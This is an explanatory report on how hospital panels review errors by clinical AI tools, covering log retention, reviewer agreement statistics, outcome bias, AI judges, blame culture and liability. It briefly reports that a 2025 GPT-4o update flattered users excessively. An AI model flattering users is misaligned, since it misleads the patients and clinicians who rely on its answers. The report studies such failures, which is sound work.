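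A different model may have the same fault. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, collected 7,010 mistakes that various models made in simulated consultations, and rewrote each as a single question. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 48% of them. The share was 74% for patient safety and triage, but only 3% for advice on lifestyle and other non-drug treatment. These figures are probably too high, because whenever both models answered safely, an AI wrote a harder version of the question and tried again. An AI also judged the answers, and medical experts confirmed only 211 of the 299 mistakes they checked.

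In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), each of the 15 worst questions out of 200 led more than half of the 34 models to make a high-risk error. A different model may therefore fail on the same case. A hospital that responds to a failure by changing vendors, or by using a second model to check the first, should run the failed case on the new model before relying on it.

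An AI can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option on 77 of 200 exam questions, however the researchers phrased them. A doctor who asks twice and gets the same reply may feel reassured without good reason.

### When reviewers can't rebuild the case

Reconstructing a case and re-running the AI requires the original request and the original system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs, including the request, the answer, the hidden instructions, any documents or web pages the AI retrieved, the AI's version and temperature setting, and access to that same version.

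The log is often gone by the time the panel meets. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, so the vendor may have deleted them during the usual delay before a conference. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Hospitals have good privacy reasons to ask for this, but those that do must keep their own copy. Either way, someone should save the evidence on the day the case is reported.

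The system may also have changed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination. A month later, xAI's chatbot Grok began to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations after someone altered its hidden instructions. An investigator who knew only the model's name would not have known about a change like that. If the old version no longer exists, reviewers can still run the case on the current one to see whether patients are in danger now, but a safe answer doesn't explain the original failure.

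Only the vendor holds some of the evidence, such as the software around the model. Ezell and colleagues propose secure arrangements that would give investigators of serious incidents access to it, but they note that developers have little incentive to share unflattering findings. Outsiders may lack even ordinary access to a product. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so their results can't show whether ChatGPT Health itself is at fault.

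If a doctor used a personal chatbot account, the hospital may have only the doctor's recollection or a screenshot. A consumer chatbot may also use stored information about its user, so the same question from a colleague's account could get a different answer. Mui and colleagues would still have the panel review such a case and ask why the hospital had no approved, logged tool for the task.

Privacy limits what reviewers can do even with a complete log. The request may contain a patient's history, and re-running it 500 times on an outside server means sending that history each time. Reviewers can remove names and dates, but they should confirm that the edited request still produces the error, since small changes can alter the answer.

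### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Vendors and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation extended the deadlines when it took effect on 27 July. According to Leaseurope, a trade body, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The later date will generally apply to software that counts as a medical device.

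Even then, the Act may not give a review panel the records it needs. Six months is long enough for most cases, but the Act requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, and for most systems it doesn't specify that these must include the full request and answer. The duty doesn't apply to a drafting tool that isn't classed as high-risk. In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold patient data, but it doesn't specifically require them to keep an AI's prompts and answers. For at least several years, a hospital that wants to re-run failed cases will need a vendor contract that provides the logs, notice of version changes and access to old versions.

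## How reliably experts judge a case

Reviewers who have the full log of a case and have re-run it may still disagree about whether the AI's answer was acceptable. Medical researchers have measured this kind of disagreement for decades, usually by giving several doctors the same patient's record and asking each whether the care was poor or whether a death was preventable.

### Measuring agreement

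Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 AI outputs. Each calls 10 of them unsafe, and they agree on 5 of those. They also agree that 85 are safe, so they agree on 90 outputs out of 100. But two people who each picked 10 outputs at random would also agree most of the time. They would both say "unsafe" for 1% of outputs (0.1 × 0.1) and both say "safe" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the reviewers did better than that:

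kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means the reviewers agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agreed. If each reviewer had called 50 outputs unsafe and they had agreed on 45 of those, they would still have agreed on 90 outputs, but kappa would be 0.80. Kappa therefore tends to be low when errors are rare, even if raw agreement is high. Some statisticians see this as a flaw and prefer other measures. But the low kappa here reflects a real problem, because each reviewer confirmed only half of the outputs the other called unsafe.

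In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012) had 30 physicians read the same 319 reports of patients who had fared badly after leaving hospital and judge whether medical care had caused the problem. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26. The most lenient physician blamed the care in 7% of cases and the strictest in 68%. All 30 agreed that the care was not to blame in seven cases, but they never all agreed that it was to blame. The physicians' experience, country and history of lawsuits did not explain how strict they were.

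Other studies have found much the same. A meta-analysis by Goldman found an average kappa of 0.31, according to *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, reviewed 23 studies and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for whether a death was preventable. Hayward and Hofer's 2001 study of American veterans' hospitals found a reliability of 0.34. Agreement was often better, from 0.21 to 0.76, on questions about adverse events. Similarly, in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee read the records of dead patients twice, and agreement was good on whether an adverse event had occurred but only fair on whether anyone could have prevented it.

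An earlier study, *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016), breaks down the sources of disagreement. Twenty-two British specialists rated the deaths of 191 patients, with at least two specialists rating each death. Only 27% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths. Another 14% came from some specialists being consistently harsher than others. The remaining 58% or so came from specialists reacting differently to particular cases, or from inconsistency. Adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers would therefore remove only a small part of the noise.

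Noise can also make bad care look more common than it is. The British reviewers judged a death probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of their ratings. After removing the effect of inconsistent reviewers, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues estimated that a typical specialist would put fewer than 1% of the deaths in those categories.

### How many reviewers a case needs

Averaging several independent ratings reduces the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings, when a single rating has reliability r:

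reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.40, three reviewers together have a reliability of 3 × 0.40 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.40), or 0.67, and six reach 0.80. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.25, as in the study of British and American deaths, reaching 0.80 takes twelve. For high-stakes decisions, such as imposing sanctions, the 2019 review suggests 8 to 17 reviews per case when kappa is 0.35.

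A hospital that already spends 35 hours investigating one important case can reasonably add twelve readings of it. But the clinic network in the earlier example reads 230 drafts and reports a month at five minutes each, so reading each one twelve times would take 230 hours. The network would do better to have one person read each draft and send the doubtful ones to two more people. To compare one month with the next, it mainly needs many cases and a similar mix of reviewers in both months.

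The formula assumes that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Three doctors who learned the same outdated dose will agree and be wrong. Forster and colleagues estimated that if three out of three reviewers call something an adverse event, it is at least 95% likely to be one. But they had no independent way to check which cases were adverse events, so they inferred this from the pattern of agreement among reviewers. Their model also implies that if 14 of 30 reviewers call a case an adverse event, it is more than 99% certain to be one, even though most said it wasn't. This follows from the model's estimate that a typical reviewer misses about a third of adverse events but raises false alarms less often. That conclusion would be hard to defend to a doctor whose case was under review.

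Low agreement among reviewers matters less in a conference than these figures suggest, because a conference mainly produces a list of things to fix. If only one of five reviewers notices a drug interaction, the other four can look it up instead of voting on it. Reliability matters more when the verdict itself has consequences, such as when a hospital withdraws a tool, publishes an error rate or uses the reviewers' labels to train a model.

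### How the outcome changes the verdict

Reviewers usually know how a case ended, and this affects their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable once it is known. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the person who made it could not have known what would happen.

In the classic experiment, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991, *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when it changed from permanent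 to temporary. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a third version that left out the outcome. They randomly assigned the versions to 191 Dutch emergency doctors and general practitioners. The table gives the share who judged the care adequate.

| Case, and the quality of care it was written to show | Bad outcome | Outcome withheld | Good outcome |
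|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury (below average) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, knowing about a bad outcome led doctors to condemn care that most of their colleagues accepted. They also put the likelihood of that outcome at 32%, compared with 15% among doctors who didn't know what had happened. In the chest pain case, doctors seem to have excused poor care when the outcome was good, though with about 64 doctors per version, the difference was roughly ten people. In a fourth case, a headache with excellent care, knowing the outcome made no difference.

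Reviewers are particularly at risk of being too lenient with near misses, because the outcome was good. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors who had failed to consider a second possible diagnosis. The trainees' reasoning was the same in both versions of each case, but the patient recovered in one and came to harm in the other. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient was harmed, on a Dutch scale where 6 is a pass. Reviewers could similarly pass an AI that overlooked a patient's warfarin because a pharmacist happened to catch the error.

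Experience doesn't seem to protect reviewers from hindsight bias. *Hindsight bias in Emergency Medicine*, from St Emlyn's, reports a study by Banham-Hall and Stevens in which senior clinicians were as prone to it as junior ones. Believing that outcomes shouldn't count doesn't help much either. People in experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988) said they should not consider outcomes when judging a decision, but did so anyway.

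### What helps

Hiding the outcome has the most direct support, since the Dutch doctors who didn't know it avoided both kinds of distortion. AHRQ PSNet, a US government agency's patient safety site, advises keeping the outcome from anyone classifying a diagnostic mistake. This is fairly easy with an AI, because reviewers can read the request, the information available at the time and the AI's answer, and give a rating before they see what happened later.

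Hiding the outcome from reviewers has two drawbacks. The written cases in the experiments contained everything relevant, but real records leave things out, and a bad outcome can be a clue that somebody missed something. The panel also needs to know how much harm occurred. Both problems are solved if reviewers record a first rating without the outcome, then learn it and say what they would change. Hiding the outcome does little if a panel reviews only harmful cases, because everyone can guess that the outcome was bad, so the panel should also review some cases that ended well.

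Reviewers should also rate cases before they discuss them. In one experiment, 13 physicians rated the care in 95 hospital records, discussed their differences in pairs and rated the records again. The reliability of the ratings rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians from different pairs, because each pair had settled on different ratings. A panel that measures its agreement after discussion will therefore greatly overestimate its reliability. Discussion is still useful, since it can correct a misread laboratory result or produce an idea for a repair.

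Another remedy is to hide whether a person or an AI wrote the text. This makes sense when a hospital wants to compare the two. Physicians in Kenya and Nigeria, for example, rated care without knowing which health workers had used an AI. Those studies weren't designed to test the effect of blinding, so it is unclear how much reviewers' opinions of AI would otherwise have swayed their ratings. Reviewers may also be able to guess the author easily from the length or tone of an answer.

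*Standardisation of information submitted to an endpoint committee* describes this problem in a trial of prostate cancer screening, where reviewers assigned causes of death without being told which men had been offered screening. Small details, such as the order of tests, revealed this. After the researchers tightened the rules for writing case summaries, the share of screening-group cases in which reviewers couldn't tell the man's group rose from 33% to 45%. More importantly, their remaining guesses were hardly better than chance. A hospital could similarly put the doctors' and the AI's answers into one template, but reviewers could then no longer judge the original wording, which may be what misled the user.

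Experts can still disagree substantially when they have structured forms and training. The British specialists who rated the 191 deaths had a detailed form and a day and a half of training, but the reliability of their ratings was only 0.27. In the English programme described in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, agreement among 67 experienced doctors was only moderate, even though they had a form, a day's training, written guidance and an expert with whom to discuss every death that might have been avoidable.

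Forms work better when they contain explicit rules. The doctors who checked ambulance charts for Trujillo and colleagues had to decide whether a child's first dose of adrenaline came at least ten minutes late, and whether any dose was at least ten times the correct size or at most half of it. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.85 for late doses and 0.96 for doses of the wrong size. AC1 gives higher values than kappa when errors are rare, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the kappas above. For the two reviewers with 100 outputs, AC1 would be 0.88 instead of 0.44. SAFE-AI's results imply that about one chart in eight had a late dose, and at that rate an AC1 of 0.85 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5, still about twice the figure for Forster's physicians.

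Most medical care, however, is too varied for such rules, as Forster and colleagues point out. A panel can write a rule for daily methotrexate because it already knows about that error. The two clinicians who agreed on all 20 labels for their constructed cases were also labelling well-known hazards.

Calibration is a form of training in which reviewers rate the same cases, compare their answers and work out a shared standard. *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training* (Strahl, Gerlich and colleagues, 2018) tested a three-day course of this kind for doctors who check reports on disability claims for German pension insurers. Afterwards the doctors had a kappa of 0.39 on the main question, compared with 0.12 for an earlier group whose two-day course was less structured. But each doctor rated only three reports, and the difference in raw agreement (60% compared with 40%) could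 be due to chance. The earlier group had reached a reliability of 0.37 in a larger evaluation, which suggests that it scored only 0.12 here because the three reports were awkward to rate. Calibration is probably worth an afternoon when a panel starts work, if only to find questions that members understand differently.

Some programmes teach reviewers about bias. Whitehead (2021), in *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, had 24 paediatric residents look for biases in their own cases, and they named an average of 3.7 per case. She did not test whether this improved their judgement.

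### Judging fluent and capable systems

An AI usually writes as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, whereas a tired colleague's note may show signs of haste. Reviewers may therefore give a polished answer more credit than it deserves. In the discharge summaries, for example, clinicians missed wrongly expanded abbreviations. As a precaution, reviewers can split the answer into separate claims and check each against the chart or a drug reference before rating the whole. Someone who hasn't seen the AI's answer can also write down what a safe one must contain, which helps reviewers spot omissions that are easy to miss in smooth prose.

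Errors are harder to identify when the AI is better at the task than its reviewers, as the hip-fracture model was on its home hospital's X-rays. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who judges nine in ten answers correctly will flag 18 of the wrong answers and 98 of the right ones, so only about one in six flagged answers is a real error. If the hospital changes the AI's answer whenever the reviewer disagrees, it will introduce more errors than it fixes.

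Adding reviewers helps if their mistakes are independent. Three such reviewers would all flag about 15 of the wrong answers and only one right answer, though they would let five errors through. But experts often make the same mistakes because they attended the same courses and read the same guidelines, so a panel should look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as a later scan or a laboratory test. Using this evidence is compatible with hiding the outcome from reviewers. A later scan can show whether the bone was broken, while reviewers who haven't seen the result judge whether the AI should have recommended the scan, given the information it had at the time.

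### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's outputs. The same technique can grade human work. SAFE-AI, the system for finding adrenaline errors, does this with a language model that reads each chart and a set of fixed rules that decides whether there was an error. Two experts had also read every chart, so SAFE-AI's results can be usefully compared with theirs.

Given the rate of late doses implied by SAFE-AI's results, the two experts must have agreed about late doses on about 88% of charts before discussion. They settled the rest by consensus, and if each settlement favoured one of them, a single expert would have matched the final answer on about 94% of charts on average. SAFE-AI also matched it on 94%. The experts did better on overdoses. They agreed about wrong doses on at least 96% of charts, so a single expert would have matched the final answer on about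 98%, compared with 85% for SAFE-AI in the results table. An AI judge can therefore match an expert on one question and do much worse on another, even within the same chart. Trujillo and colleagues add that some of the disagreements between SAFE-AI and the doctors were justifiable differences in judgement.

AI judges did less well in other recent comparisons. Medical experts confirmed only 71% of the mistakes they checked among those flagged by Proniakin and colleagues' AI judge, and the model that agreed best with Marks and colleagues' doctors missed nearly every diagnosis in one group. Before trusting an AI judge, a hospital should therefore check how many known errors it catches and how many of the errors it flags are real, and compare both figures with those of individual experts. All of these studies used models weaker than the best now available, so a current model may well do better.

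The case for letting AI judges decide is stronger than it first appears. Another doctor would often reverse a human reviewer's verdict, and a human reviewer can't read 20,000 drafts a month. An AI judge can read them all and apply the same instructions to each. A hospital can also test it for bias in an afternoon, by repeating Caplan's experiment with the good and bad endings swapped, or by giving it the same wrong answer in plain and polished prose. Testing a panel of busy doctors this way is much harder, especially if they mustn't know the test's purpose.

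The main argument against using an AI judge is that it can be consistently wrong. The Spearman-Brown formula doesn't apply to twenty runs of one model because their errors aren't independent. Averaging the runs removes random variation but leaves whatever the model gets wrong every time. If the judge shares a gap in drug knowledge with the model it is grading, it will approve the same bad answer in every clinic, whereas a strict doctor's errors affect only the cases that doctor reads. If nobody checks the AI judge, the hospital also has no doctor who can explain to a patient why the review found nothing wrong.

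For now, it makes sense to use an AI judge for the first review. It can check every output and pass the ones it flags to human reviewers, along with a random sample of the rest. The reviewers should record their own ratings before they see the AI's, or they may move towards it as the paired physicians moved towards each other. Where experts have written an exact rule and the facts are in structured fields, as with a tenfold overdose, software can reasonably hold the order until a pharmacist has reviewed it. People, preferably at least three, should judge whether a busy doctor should have questioned a plausible answer.

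## Blame, candour and legal protection

When reviewers call an AI's answer unsafe, somebody will usually ask why a doctor accepted it. If the explanation could damage the doctor's reputation or lead to dismissal, the doctor has a reason to avoid disclosing the case, and colleagues on the panel have a reason to be lenient.

### How blame affects reports and verdicts

Fear of blame is one reason staff report so little of the harm that record reviewers later find. It can also soften reviewers' judgements. By 2013 about a third of American radiologists had joined RADPEER, a peer review scheme run by their professional college. A radiologist reading a patient's new scan also scores a colleague's report on an earlier scan, from 1 for agreement to 4 for missing a diagnosis that a radiologist should almost always make.

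*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes a trial of this scoring system in a Canadian partnership of about 80 radiologists. Reviewers scored 1,705 reports, agreed with 1,690 and found significant errors in ten (0.6%). But *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) gives an estimated everyday error rate of 3–5%, which would mean roughly 50 to 85 errors in 1,705 reports.

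Part of the gap has an innocent explanation. The trial left out CT and MRI scans, which produce more disagreements, and more than a fifth of the reports were on mammograms, where reviewers disputed nothing. But O'Keeffe and colleagues cite a study of written comments by reviewers elsewhere, some of whom had criticised a report and still marked it as agreement.

*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) reports similar behaviour among doctors at Stanford's children's hospital. Each specialty had its own review committee, whose members were reluctant to hold a close colleague responsible for an error. When a case involved several specialties, they blamed one another.

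Anonymity doesn't necessarily make reviewers harsher. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (2009), surgeons and residents rated cases anonymously. Even when they identified an issue with a physician, they called the care inappropriate only 2% of the time and controversial 26% of the time, though most of the care may have been acceptable. Residents were more likely than senior surgeons to identify an issue with a physician, but less likely to rate the care as controversial or inappropriate.

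Reviewers of an AI case have an easier way out, because they can blame the software without offending anyone in the room.

### Just culture and the errors surgeons forgive

A just culture is a policy of learning from honest errors and disciplining people only for reckless conduct. A widely used version, associated with the engineer and lawyer David Marx, sorts conduct into three classes. The table applies these classes to a doctor who accepts the AI's antibiotic recommendation for the patient on warfarin.

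| Class | What the doctor did | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Meant to check for interactions, took a phone call and forgot | Support the doctor and fix the conditions that made the slip likely |
| At-risk behaviour | Stopped checking for interactions after months of good answers from the AI | Coach the doctor and remove the reasons for the shortcut |
| Reckless conduct | Saw an interaction alert, understood the danger and approved the drug anyway to finish early | Discipline |

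The table classifies conduct without considering the patient's outcome, so a slip that kills someone belongs in the same category as a harmless one, and a pharmacist catching a reckless approval doesn't make it less reckless. Outcome bias makes this principle hard to apply.

Most of the difficult AI cases will probably be at-risk behaviour. Hospitals buy drafting tools to save time, and doctors lose that benefit if they recheck everything. Managers in the British health service use the Incident Decision Tree to consider whether a similarly qualified colleague would have done the same in the same circumstances. Periop Leader (2014) reports that Vanderbilt's medical centre adapted it into a flow chart for choosing conference cases, which helps staff "weed out the issues that are about an individual's practice". If an AI is usually reliable, many colleagues would have accepted the same draft.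 That is a good reason not to punish the doctor, but it also means the same thing will happen again unless somebody changes the workflow.

The sociologist Charles Bosk spent eighteen months observing surgical teams at an American teaching hospital and described how they treated mistakes in *Forgive and Remember* (1979). Senior surgeons forgave technical errors, where a trainee's skill fell short, and errors of judgement, where a surgeon chose the wrong treatment. They expected the person to admit the mistake promptly and not keep repeating it. They did not forgive what Bosk called normative errors, such as lying, hiding a problem or neglecting a patient, because these showed that the trainee couldn't be trusted. He also described "quasi-normative" errors, which broke a particular senior surgeon's personal rules, such as how to tie a knot. Trainees could get into trouble for these even if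 they had done nothing dangerous.

This account fits a recollection published by MDedge, in which the surgeon Dr Dunphy was sure to be angry with residents who failed to take responsibility for a mistake or tried to blame someone else.

This code could discourage candour about AI. A resident who tells the conference that "the AI recommended it" may be giving the most useful fact in the case, but surgeons trained under these rules can hear it as an excuse. A moderator can avoid the problem by presenting the AI's answer as part of the timeline, so that the resident doesn't have to bring it up in self-defence.

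### Replacing scores with shared cases

Many radiology departments have replaced scoring with peer learning, in which colleagues share instructive cases without grading each other. *Transitioning to Peer Learning* (Lee, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes the change at a hospital network in Philadelphia. Under the old scheme, radiologists reviewed randomly selected cases twice a year. A committee of three looked at the serious discrepancies and notified the original radiologist only if it agreed with the reviewer. This process identified five significant discrepancies in 2018.

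From January 2019, the department asked radiologists to submit at least two cases a month and encouraged them to submit one whenever they noticed something. They could label a case as a learning opportunity or as a "great call", for impressive work by a colleague. The department removed names before showing cases at its conferences, which it held twice as often as before. Radiologists submitted 416 cases that year.

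The two totals count different things. Of the 416 cases, 146 (35%) were great calls and 270 were learning opportunities, which included minor errors. The five from 2018 were all errors that the committee had confirmed as significant. Selection had also changed, because radiologists now submitted cases in which they had already noticed something. Such cases will contain many more errors than a random sample, regardless of how anyone feels about blame. The quota of two cases a month may also have increased submissions, although radiologists averaged just under 17 a year, not 24.

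The radiologists mostly liked the new scheme. Of the 22 who answered a survey, 17 said it gave them more opportunities to learn, though nine found the old one easier to use. Several worried that managers would use the new records to judge them. The new scheme was meant only for learning, but it produced far more evidence about each person than the old one, which was meant to measure performance and found too few errors to do so. The department chair promised not to calculate error rates from these records, and Lee and colleagues believe that support from senior leaders was decisive.

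A second department, at Kaiser Permanente, reported a similar change in *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review*. Submissions rose from 3 to 36 a month, and monthly participation rose from 5 radiologists to about 35. Improvement projects rose from 5 to 61. According to *Peer Learning*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, the department received 72 submissions in almost two years under the old scheme and 900 in a little over two years under the new one.

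The department therefore started about one project for every 14 or 15 submissions under each scheme. This is mildly reassuring, because a large influx of trivial cases should have lowered that rate. But the department decided what counted as a project, and it had designed the new programme to produce projects.

Neither study assigned departments or radiologists at random, and neither measured whether patients did better. The studies are good evidence that radiologists will share many more cases when they are asked to and aren't graded, but can't show how much of the increase came from removing the grades.

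A panel that reviews AI could still use the "great call". A pharmacist who stops the warfarin prescription has found a near miss, and may be more willing to report it for praise than on a form headed "incident". The panel could also collect cases in which the AI caught a doctor's mistake. Without them, doctors at the meeting would see only the AI's failures and might learn to ignore good advice, as many of the officers in Kenya did.

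### Taking the names off

Another way to reduce blame is to present cases anonymously. Aaronson, Wittels and colleagues surveyed 1,248 residents in 33 American emergency medicine programmes for *The Impact of Anonymity in Emergency Medicine Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (2019), and 1,002 replied. The table gives the share of respondents who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Anonymous conferences | Named conferences |
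|---|---|---|
| The conference feels punitive | 4% | 12% |
| I am comfortable submitting my own cases | 69% | 69% |
| Discussion focuses on errors in thinking | 59% | 59% |
| Discussion focuses on system errors | 82% | 75% |
| Mistakes have led to positive changes | 66% | 69% |

Residents found anonymous conferences less punitive and slightly more focused on systems. But they reported just as much attention to errors in individuals' thinking and were no more willing to submit their own cases. The survey compared programmes, so other differences between them may explain the results. Programmes volunteered to take part, and Aaronson and colleagues suspect that those with a poor safety culture stayed away.

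Removing names may not change what clinicians find interesting. In *Learning from morbidity and mortality conferences*, 74% of the lessons recorded were about individual performance and 87% were technical. Clinicians said in interviews that they found technical matters during an operation more interesting and easier to control.

Some residents in Aaronson and colleagues' survey disliked anonymity because the doctor involved couldn't stand up and explain the decision. Experts also disagree about anonymity. *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies* reports that three of its four authors thought it supported a culture of safety, and that one thought naming people could help them develop if the setting was supportive.

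The doctor's explanation is especially useful in an AI case. An audit log can show that a doctor accepted a draft after four seconds, but not whether the doctor trusted the AI, misread the screen or had already checked the drug elsewhere. One person could interview the doctor beforehand and present the explanation to the panel without naming them. In a small clinic everyone will know who it was anyway, so how the panel behaves will matter more than anonymity.

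### Whether blamelessness protects poor practice

Some doctors think the reform has gone too far. Russell (2021), in *Improving surgery*, accepts that the newer approach has found real faults in systems, but describes the surgeon as demoted from "captain" of the ship to "crew member". A physician writing for KevinMD (2014) complains that half of one conference was spent on a general theory of error, and that it is now hard to find anyone who will say "I did something wrong". The Hospitalist gives the example of a collapsed lung that nobody noticed after a doctor inserted a line into a large vein. People at the conference would once have asked which resident had failed to look at the X-ray, but now they ask what system should have made sure that someone looked at it.

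Critics of focusing on systems have a point, because sometimes the resident didn't look. If the same resident fails to look in five cases and the conference discusses only a system problem each time, nobody addresses the resident's repeated failure.

Stanford's children's hospital reviews cases separately from individual performance. Twelve specialty committees look for faults in systems, teamwork and decision-making, without attributing them to named individuals. If a committee notices a possible problem with someone's competence or behaviour, it refers it to a separate, confidential process and continues with the rest of the case. The committees review about 207 cases a year, and the separate processes handle about ten. Sandborg and colleagues report the committees' share as 99.5%, but it is about 95% based on these numbers.

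The arrangement allows the hospital to pursue both learning and discipline, but its results don't show that the separate process catches the doctors it should. Ten cases a year could mean that incompetence is rare or that committees still hesitate to report a colleague. Committee members rated the process as non-punitive, at 4.2 out of 5, but the survey didn't go to everyone whose work they had reviewed.

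The separation is also incomplete, since what a doctor admits in the learning process can start the other process. A hospital can't safely keep a promise of complete confidentiality, so it should tell staff this in advance and explain what would trigger the other process.

In AI cases, someone outside the panel should also check whether the same user appears in many cases. If one doctor approves every draft unread, someone should talk to that doctor, but if thirty do, the screen they use probably needs to change.

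### Who takes the blame for an AI's error

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one with little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and in her analogy the operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots mishandled the aircraft. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

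A doctor who signs an AI's draft is in a similar position. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said they remained responsible for decisions even though they didn't control how the AI worked. One physician wanted developers to share the responsibility but thought this was unlikely. Patients also wanted a physician to be responsible, which makes it harder to solve the problem by reassigning blame.

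In a Romanian survey reported in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 77% of respondents held the clinician responsible for an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, about 50% the developer, and 28% the healthcare institution. Many named more than one party. The ranking fits Elish's argument, though it may also reflect a sensible belief that the clinician had the last chance to prevent the error.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked American adults to judge invented cases in which a doctor's choice of chemotherapy dose had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it and giving the standard one did not protect the doctor in the same way.

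*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to laypeople and physicians in Germany. In its scenario, the patient, Ella, has ovarian cancer, and the AI is the hospital's standard tool. Following the AI can reduce a doctor's exposure to blame.

Mock jurors also judged doctors more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality than if it had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake in both versions.

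Real juries hear expert witnesses, argue with one another and see the injured patient, so these experiments can't predict verdicts. But the experiments do suggest that doctors have a legal motive to follow an AI they doubt. Doctors who follow bad advice can point to the AI, whereas if they wrongly override it, the audit log will show that they had a warning. A panel should therefore treat a well-reasoned override as good practice even when the outcome was bad.

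Hospitals can also attract blame. In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, 376 participants judged whether a patient would be justified in suing a hospital over surgery. Depending on the version of the case, a surgeon, a junior doctor or an AI had obtained the patient's consent. When the patient had been told about the possible complications beforehand, median support for suing was 20 on a 100-point scale with the AI and 10 with either doctor. Support rose substantially in all three versions when nobody had disclosed the complications, and non-disclosure had a far larger effect than the involvement of an AI.

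### The American Medical Association's framework

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American physicians' group, published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. The framework, which the AMA described as a call for "clear accountability", gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities.

The AMA reasons that doctors control little of how AI is developed and used, so they shouldn't be the ones responsible for preventing the harm, as Vaidya reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (2026). This turns an argument close to Elish's into policy. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, the contract terms under which a customer agrees to cover a vendor's losses, according to Bruce's *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*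 (2026).

*Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November the AMA called for matching state and federal laws to protect physicians who used an AI product as intended. The laws would also require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that required the use of a product would be responsible for any harmful errors that resulted.

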